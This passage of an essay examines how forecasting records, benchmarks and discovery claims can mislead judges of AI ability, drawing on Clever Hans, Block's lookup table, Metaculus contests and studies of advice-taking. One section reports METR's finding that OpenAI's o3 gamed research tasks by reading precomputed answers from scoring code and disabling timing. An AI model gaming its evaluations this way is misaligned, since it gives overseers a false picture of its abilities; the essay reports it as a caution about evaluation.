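| Rain on Saturday | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Strike over by Friday | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Mayor re-elected | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Petrol price up this month | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Minister out by June | No | 20% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.49 |
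| Average | | | 0.068 | | 0.158 |

Anna did better. A novice can work this out with subtraction and multiplication, without knowing how either forecaster made their predictions.

The squaring makes the rule proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, shows how a simpler rule fails. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with higher scores being better, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, but someone who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

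Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the formula that explains why the Brier score avoids this. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecaster who says q can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second part is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. The first part comes from chance, which no forecast can remove, and is the same for everyone who answers the question. In the long run, the difference between two forecasters' scores therefore reflects how far each was from the true probabilities, even though nobody learns what those were. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that it is much harder to find out how far a single forecaster is from the truth. A novice can therefore learn that Anna is a better forecaster than Bruno without learning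 how good Anna is.

### How many questions it takes

Anna's whole lead comes from the question about the minister. On the other four questions, both have a total of 0.30.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how many questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. If every event has roughly an even chance of happening, a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off still has about a 16% chance of outscoring one who knows the exact probabilities over 100 questions. Over 400 questions, the chance is about 2%. MacKay once won a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York by 0.002 points, and concluded that the win was probably luck.

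The calculation works for other gaps too. A forecaster who is off by e loses an average of e² per question to the one who knows the probabilities. Over N questions, luck typically moves the difference between their average scores by about e/√N. For the better forecaster to lead with a probability of about 98%, the average loss has to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck, which gives

N = 4/e².

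| Weaker forecaster's error | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |

If neither forecaster is perfect, and their errors are unrelated and typically 10 and 15 percentage points, the same reasoning gives about 830 questions. In Aldous's simulations, the better of two such forecasters won a 100-question contest 78% of the time.

By these numbers, if the best human forecasters were within 2 points of the true probabilities, even a mind that knew them exactly would need 10,000 questions to stand out. But what counts as the true probability depends on what a forecaster could know, and a superior mind might find evidence that turns a toss-up into a near-certainty, as astronomers do for eclipses. If it gave 90% to one outcome on each question and was right 90% of the time, while its rival could only say 50%, it would have about a 99% chance of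 being ahead after 15 questions. An advantage that large is possible only if the events are predictable enough.

### How records mislead

Suppose 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. An observer who hears only about that person may credit them with skill, but their chance of getting an eleventh question right is still 50%. Ten right answers would have been good evidence of skill if the observer had picked that person before the first question. A company that tested 1,024 versions of a forecasting program and published only the best record would create the same illusion.

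Large contests can select lucky forecasters over the most accurate ones. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' forecasts varied more, and a few scored better because they happened to err in the direction of what actually occurred. When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, the better ones won more often. The simulation assumes that contestants' errors are unrelated, but Aldous concedes that real forecasters who read the same evidence will tend to err together.

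Testing the winners again on new questions can show whether they were just lucky. Aldous quotes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who did this with "superforecasters", the top performers in a series of forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row. If they had won by luck, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

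A short record is unreliable evidence of skill even without a crowd of people guessing at random. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average score, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. A football contest with 64 matches is also too short. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) estimates that the winner of one such contest, with 57 entrants, would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of winning, even if the winner's probabilities had been exactly right.

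Forecasters can also look good by answering easy questions. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who always forecasts 10% gets a better average score, 0.09, with no more skill. Elo ratings can be used to compare chess players who never meet, but MacKay concludes there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests making all forecasters answer every question, so that nobody gains by choosing the easy ones.

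Related questions make a record look longer than it is. Someone who correctly predicts a party's victory in ten regions may have been right about only one thing, a national swing. If the score differences on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the record is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine.

A forecaster may also be repeating somebody else's opinion, like the disciples of Goldman's guru. On some questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasters, contestants receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough results on market questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests.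 Without that correction, if all 527 had merely matched the market, about 26 would have passed the usual 5% test by luck. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that machines had probably caught up with the best people. On the market questions, both groups may owe much of their accuracy to the market.

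Finally, both conditions and forecasters can change. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no", and Metaculus told its own AI forecasters in their standard instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That advice is sensible on average, but a forecaster who leans towards "no" can build an excellent record in quiet years and then do badly in a crisis. The rules also let people update their programs mid-season, so the record under one name might belong to several different systems.

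### AI and human forecasters in 2026

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The Cup is a weak test of who is best, since it has only about fifty questions a season and, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says, luck plays a large part. In the spring, people came first and second and an AI came third. On the summer leaderboard for 20 August, shown in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an AI led with 661 points, but people were close behind with 621 and 588.

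The size of the field can also make a result look better than it is. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own programs came 33rd in the spring Cup, which would put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, called FutureEval, between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, as it calls the AI forecasters. It combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and scores the bots on each question by

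100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the humans 50%, the bots get about 18 points. If they said the same, the score is 0. This is a version of the log score, another proper rule, which punishes confident mistakes severely. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 on the basic log score if the event happens but costs 2.3 if it doesn't.

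Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history of the gap:

| Season | Professionals' lead per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The professionals would lead by 20 points if they gave the actual outcome 50% each time and the bots gave it 41%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13% against 50%. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear about 93% of the time. If the real difference were 0.26 points, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions to detect it, which would take two centuries at three seasons a year.

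*FutureEval Spring Results* warns that this kind of result does not prove the teams are equal. The spring data were compatible with anything from a 4.87 lead for the professionals to a 2.37 lead for the bots.

The design deals with several of the problems above. In the spring, both teams answered the same 99 questions, which Metaculus had drawn at random from the larger tournament. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It also chose the bot team by results on other questions, so luck on those questions gave the team no advantage in the comparison. However, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half.

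A reader can infer, without knowing how the bots work, that they improved greatly between spring 2025 and 2026, and that as a team they now forecast about as well as some of the best people on questions like these. The results do not show that the bots are far better than people. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, although individual rankings depend more on luck than the team result does.

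The two teams may also have become hard to separate because their forecasts had grown more alike. The margin of error in spring 2026 was less than half that of a year earlier, with about the same number of questions, which suggests such a change. Both teams may be close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance, or they may be reading the same news. If they are near the limit, better bots would gain little on such questions, and the comparison would be close to saturation.

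Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. The company, which provides their forecasts to clients, says it has not found language models to be as good in that work. It admits that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also says that Metaculus's questions are all short-term.

### Forecasts that come due too late

The questions in the spring comparison had answers within about five months, so success on them is weaker evidence about a forecast for 2050. People in 2000 could trust the eclipse prediction for 2130 because astronomers had been right about earlier eclipses and the same laws of motion govern all of them. Nobody has a comparable reason to think politics in 2050 will follow the patterns of this spring. Testing twenty-year forecasts directly would take twenty years, and by then the AI system that made them would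 probably be out of use.

Some decisions depend on a single event. Suppose one adviser gives a catastrophe this decade a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the second adviser by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90), which is almost no evidence. If one does happen, the evidence favours the first adviser by a factor of ten, but it comes too late for people to prepare. Until then, people can judge the two advisers only by their record on other questions, and an adviser who forecast honestly when little was at stake might not do so when the stakes are high.

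In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast for a Democratic win. If they win, people will see whether the market crashes, but not whether it would have crashed anyway. Advice on choosing between two policies has the same problem, since people will see the results of only one.

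## Good answers without intelligence, from Clever Hans to lookup tables

A forecaster who copies the market price can build a good record without any skill at forecasting. Other right answers can also mislead a judge if they come from a hidden helper or a memorised list. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### The horse that added fractions

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors every day in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions in German by tapping a forefoot or moving his head. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time and spelled the German word for a parasol that a woman was holding. According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), experienced educators put Hans at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

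Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. They also ruled out any familiar kind of unintentional signal. Many people took their report to mean that Hans could think, though the group had not tried to find that out.

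Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then compared how Hans answered when the questioner knew the solution and when nobody present did. He alternated the two kinds of trial so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know both. They then repeated each sum with the answer known.

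| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 4 of 49 | 41 of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | none | all |

Pfungst could therefore conclude that Hans could not add, read or count without help, even before he knew what the help was. Tests with large blinders then suggested that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

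Pfungst finally spotted the signals by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten unconsciously bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making them deliberately.

Hans had an unusual skill, since he reacted to movements that the circus manager had missed. But the questioner was doing the arithmetic. Hans answered just as well when Pfungst didn't say the question, even in a whisper.

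A slightly careless test would have made Hans's ability look real. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge. Von Osten counted such trials as if Hans had not seen the questioner. Counted that way, Hans would have been right in about 34 of 64 trials without seeing anybody.

Von Osten also explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and then lost respect for them. This excuse covers exactly the trials that could have proved von Osten wrong. One test would be to make the questioner believe a wrong answer. Hans would tap the right sum if he could add, and the wrong one if he was watching the questioner.

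### Block's machine

Better tests exposed Hans because he behaved differently when his helper was ignorant. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a paper from 1981, asks whether even a perfect test of behaviour would be enough. The philosopher Ned Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. His example is a machine that takes a typed conversation test lasting, say, an hour:

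1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. Programmers go through all of them and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible throughout.
3. They store these conversations in the machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints the next line, B. If the judge then types C, it finds one that begins with A, B, C, and so on.
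4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, and passes every test of that length.
5. All it does is look things up. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.
6. So a capacity for sensible behaviour is not enough to make something intelligent.

Chess programmers have built a small version of this machine. Their endgame tables list the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces, about 420 trillion positions. A program can play these endings without error, which no grandmaster can do, just by looking up each position. The intelligence belongs to the people who figured out how to fill in the tables by working backwards from checkmate. The tables have no entries for positions with eight or more pieces, but someone who watched only these endings might think they had found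 a superhuman chess player.

### How big the table would be

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per character. This means that each character, given those before it, is on average about as hard to guess as a coin toss, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. Suppose the judge types 400 characters in total, which is about 80 words or two minutes of ordinary typing. The number of plausible texts is then

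2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

The machine needs a reply for everything the judge might type. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a table that stored one reply on every atom would be too small by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰. It would run out of atoms after the judge had typed about 266 characters, or about 53 words.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends the Turing test. He wants to reconcile the standard philosophical view that passing cannot be sufficient for intelligence with the strong impression that a machine which really passed would be intelligent. He treats the test like an interactive proof, in which a judge asks unpredictable questions and accepts a tiny risk of error. He also adds a condition to the behavioural definition of intelligence, which is that the machine must reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially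 with the length of the conversation.

A judge who sees only the replies cannot observe how much the machine stores, but can rule out Block's full table because it would not fit inside the universe. A partial table the size of the universe would cover fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ of the texts the judge might type, so an unpredictable judge would almost certainly type something outside it. Real judges are more predictable, since many begin with a greeting and ask the same questions. A designer could store good replies to those, so the judge has to ask things the designer did not foresee.

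### What remains of Block's argument

Block accepted that his machine might be physically impossible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so he needed only a machine that could exist in principle. Shieber's argument does little to weaken Block's on this point. If two systems could give the same replies while only one was intelligent, the replies are evidence of intelligence but not what intelligence consists of.

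In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's lookup-table machine, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. This view is attractive because the machine could not give a well-informed answer about something that happened after the programmers finished, unless they had foreseen it. A defender of Block could reply that an intelligent prisoner without newspapers would have the same trouble, and that the programmers could write the replies such a person would give.

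If nothing could hold the table, someone judging a real system can mostly disregard it, and a long, unpredictable conversation is strong evidence that the system can produce sensible replies it has not stored. Such a conversation does not show how general that ability is. A real program could combine many stored answers with a few rules for adapting them, and Shieber's limit on storage would not rule it out. But the fewer answers a program stores, the more it must work out for itself, and the closer it comes to what most people mean by intelligence.

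Block's view implies that some kinds of processing are unintelligent, but it does not imply that intelligent processing has to resemble ours.

### Memorised answers in AI systems

An AI system can easily store the answers to a test, even though it can't store every possible conversation. A popular benchmark might have 500 questions, and these often circulate with their answers on the internet, where AI companies collect training text.

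In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested whether language models had memorised the questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They gave the models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model, completed the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so for 3.8%. When tested on problems that appeared after its release, Qwen completed none exactly. Mathematical skill would not let a model guess the exact wording of half the questions, so Qwen had almost certainly seen them in training.

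This had already misled researchers, some of whom had found that Qwen scored better on MATH-500 after further training with random rewards. When Wu and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems instead, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement.

Programming tests have the same weakness. SWE-bench asks models to repair real faults in public software. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models only the description of a fault, without the program, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on projects in SWE-bench and 53% on other projects. Some of the 53% may come from sensible guesses from the description. The gap suggests that models remembered the test, although SWE-bench's projects are also famous, and a model might know their structure without having seen the test. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified,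 a selection of 500 of these tasks, partly because leading models could reproduce the original repairs or details of the descriptions for some tasks.

Another method is to change the questions slightly. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Aryan Gulati and colleagues altered variable names and numbers in 100 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American students. These changes should leave the problems about as difficult as before. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, scored 41.9% on the full set of original problems, and its accuracy dropped by 19.6 percentage points on the altered versions. It still solved many of the altered problems, so it evidently had some ability, but its original score had exaggerated that ability.

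These results apply to particular models and tests, and o1-preview dates from 2024. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain as memorisation. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture before, so the training text could not have contained a proof.

### Shortcuts and nearby tasks

A system can also get a high score on a new problem without doing what the testers wanted. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited loopholes in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks (30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set (0.7%). METR attributes the difference partly to models being able to see the scoring code in the first set. When asked for a faster program in one task, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated and returned it.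 It also disabled part of the timing.

A judge who saw only the score would have thought o3 was brilliant at writing fast programs. The score instead reflected o3's considerable skill at finding the loophole, just as Hans's answers reflected his skill at reading von Osten's head movements.

Even when a system succeeds without any trick, its ability may be narrower than it looks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether an AI model that could predict orbits had also learned the laws behind them. They trained the model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then gave it some further training to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, this should have been easy. Instead, the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense, and different samples of solar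 systems gave different laws.

The model predicted orbits accurately enough that anyone could have relied on it to know where a planet would be next month, but this success was poor evidence about a closely related question. The experiment shows that excellent predictions need not come from a general understanding of the subject. It used a small model trained on a single kind of data, so it does not show that large language models have the same limitation.

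### Who found the enzyme system

A result can also be real and new to science while people dispute who produced it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a system found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The gene-editing tool CRISPR also began with unusual repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic said Claude had found the system "autonomously", with only high-level direction from its scientists.

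About 950 Claude agents, each on its own part of the job, had searched for 21 hours. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), one of them spotted the repeats around an enzyme "by eye". Biologists already knew about the enzyme, so the claim to novelty rested on the repeats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that Anthropic's technical report does not show that the enzyme is active and says that its function in the virus is unknown.

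Anyone with the DNA sequence can check that the repeats are there, but finding them may not have taken much intelligence. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed Anthropic's paper, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

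Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection. He said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He worried that his team's conversations with Claude had helped to train later models. But he did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

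Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point does not answer Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The other two, if correct, would rule out both ways his conversations could have reached the project. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for them, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

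The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. Two groups that search the same kind of viral DNA can find the same repeats, just as Ramanujan rediscovered theorems that Europeans already knew. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If several human teams had noticed them independently, Claude could have too. But if the systems were easy to notice, the finding is weaker evidence of Claude's intelligence.

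Better evidence would come from details that only a copyist would have. Mestre's team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" because it first found them in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. If an agent had used that name, or repeated a mistake from the team's drafts, independent discovery would be much harder to believe. None of the reports mentions such a detail.

Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis on how much humans guided Claude. Its announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report divides the project into two phases. In the first, the agents searched without human intervention and delivered reports to human reviewers. In the second, the human authors directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system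 "mostly, though not entirely".

The first phase is therefore the better test of what Claude can do. Even there, a prompt can contribute to the result by telling the agents which enzymes or viruses to examine. If the agents produced many leads and the reviewers picked out the interesting one, some of the judgement was human. One striking result from a very large search may also be partly luck, like the best record among many forecasters.

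MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports the view that the question of authorship is misconceived, because new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools. On this view, presenting AI as the discoverer misdescribes how science works. This may be a sensible way to share credit, but it does not help anyone judge how capable Claude is, because a team's success is little evidence of what one member could do alone.

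### Controls that do not require following the reasoning

Pfungst's method could settle much of this dispute. Someone who had never heard of the enzyme system could write a new prompt and repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's team first mentioned its work. If that version also found the repeats, neither Mestre's conversations nor hints from a scientist who knew the answer could explain it. Biologists could also hide invented patterns in a DNA database and count how many the agents found when run by someone who didn't know what the patterns were.

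Such controls work even when the judge does not know how the trick is done. Before Pfungst found the head movements, people had proposed that Hans relied on smell, changes in the voice, electric currents or rays from the human brain. Stumpf expected some sort of whisper. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans could not get it from him by any of these means, or by any that nobody had thought of. Similarly, new problems rule out memorised answers without the judge having to know which old problems the system has stored.

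Both controls fail if information gets in some other way. Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates when the questioner did not know it, but his keeper happened to be present and knew those four. The test requires that nobody the horse can see knows the answer. For an AI system, the answer must not be in the files it can open or on the websites it can search. This is why it matters how a result was produced, including what the training data contained, who wrote the instructions and how many attempts failed.

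Varying the conditions is less reliable because the judge has to guess which changes matter. Adding an eighth piece immediately exposes a seven-piece endgame table, but rearranging the seven never would. A poor result after a change is also ambiguous, because the new version may be harder or the change may have disturbed the system for an unrelated reason. Pfungst dealt with this by mixing in ordinary trials, on which Hans continued to do well.

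Judges of a superintelligence would have one advantage over Pfungst, because they could ask questions that no human can answer, and so no questioner could give away the answer. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, nobody's face could have shown it which step to take next. People could still guide it in other ways, as Alpöge did for months, so judges would also need a record of who suggested what.

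## People given advice and arguments by AI systems

Pfungst ran controlled trials to find out what the horse Clever Hans could do, but most people who get advice from a machine have seen few or none of its past answers when they decide whether to act on the next one. Psychologists have found that people often reject advice that is better than their own judgement, and that they also accept wrong advice.

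### Rejecting a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people, mostly of student age, to act as business school admissions officers. They read details of past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had performed, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted this from the same details. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants next to the true results, a second made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten further predictions within 5 percentiles of the truth.

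Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by using their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not discourage them from relying on their own judgement in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another person, and when the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

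The participants were partly right to lose confidence in the admissions model. Its predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average. If the applicants' true positions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, so the model was only slightly better than a constant guess. The participants were worse than one, with an average error of about 27, but they held the model's errors against it more than they held their own against themselves. People also expected too much of models. In the largest airline study, those who had seen no predictions thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6.

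Some of them also had little evidence that the model was better. In the first study, only 61 of the 90 people who saw both records saw the model do better over the 15 applicants. But in the largest airline study about 90% saw it do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a large enough advantage would outweigh the visible errors, but they did not find out how large it would have to be.

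### Preferring an algorithm before seeing its record

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They then calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears "163" and changes the guess to 156.5, they have moved halfway towards the advice and so given it a weight of 50%. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. Two further experiments used the same method.

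| Task | Weight on "algorithm's" advice | Weight on "people's" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 45% | 30% |
| A song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive someone would find a date | 38% | 26% |

In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to let an algorithm's estimate, rather than another participant's, decide their bonus, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

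The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no record of the algorithm's performance, and the people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model's predictions also tended to choose it or were roughly indifferent. People often start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose some of it when they see mistakes. Their initial opinion cannot come from the particular algorithm's results, which they have not seen, so neither paper shows people recognising a better judge from its record.

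Professional experience did not help people use algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals on questions that included two geopolitical forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than the public's.

### When people accept and when they refuse

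*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, proposes that people prefer AI to humans only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and that the task does not depend on what is special about their own case. When both conditions held, the average difference was 0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI. Otherwise it was 0.50 in favour of humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

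MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection as a task where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where they resist it. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says people feel that AI cannot understand their personal situation. If he is right, patients could believe that an AI diagnoses better than doctors on average and still refuse it because they think their own case is different.

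In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported that people prefer a human medical provider to an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that this preference held only when both providers had equally good past results. When people were told that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it.

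Real patients may be more reluctant. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI advice as highly as human advice when they only had to evaluate it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. *When it really matters* reports that, for particularly important decisions, people become less willing to use an algorithm that is recognisably better than a human expert.

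Aversion may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed two decades of experiments with consumers and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. The difference was smaller in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm. Many switched to the algorithm when they learned about its performance, but many others did not.

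### Following wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether better explanations help people tell good advice from bad, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. More detailed advice and explanations in words changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes.

Such a change can look like better judgement. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and people follow a share a of the correct advice and a share b of the wrong advice. Their accuracy is then

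0.75a + 0.25(1 − b).

Suppose people answer questions with two possible answers, using advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time. If they follow 60% of its correct advice and 60% of its incorrect advice, they are right 55% of the time. If an explanation makes them follow 80% of both, they are right 65% of the time, although they are no better at spotting errors. With an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the same explanation would reduce their accuracy from 45% to 35%.

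Explanations can also make errors more convincing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes two studies from 2024. In one, ChatGPT explanations that supported a wrong answer made people less accurate. In the other, people answering medical questions checked fewer facts and did worse when they had access to AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

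The teams in that study were fairly careful overall. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice. But if one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. Being good at the questions did not predict being good at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored too much advice, and some weak ones accepted too much.

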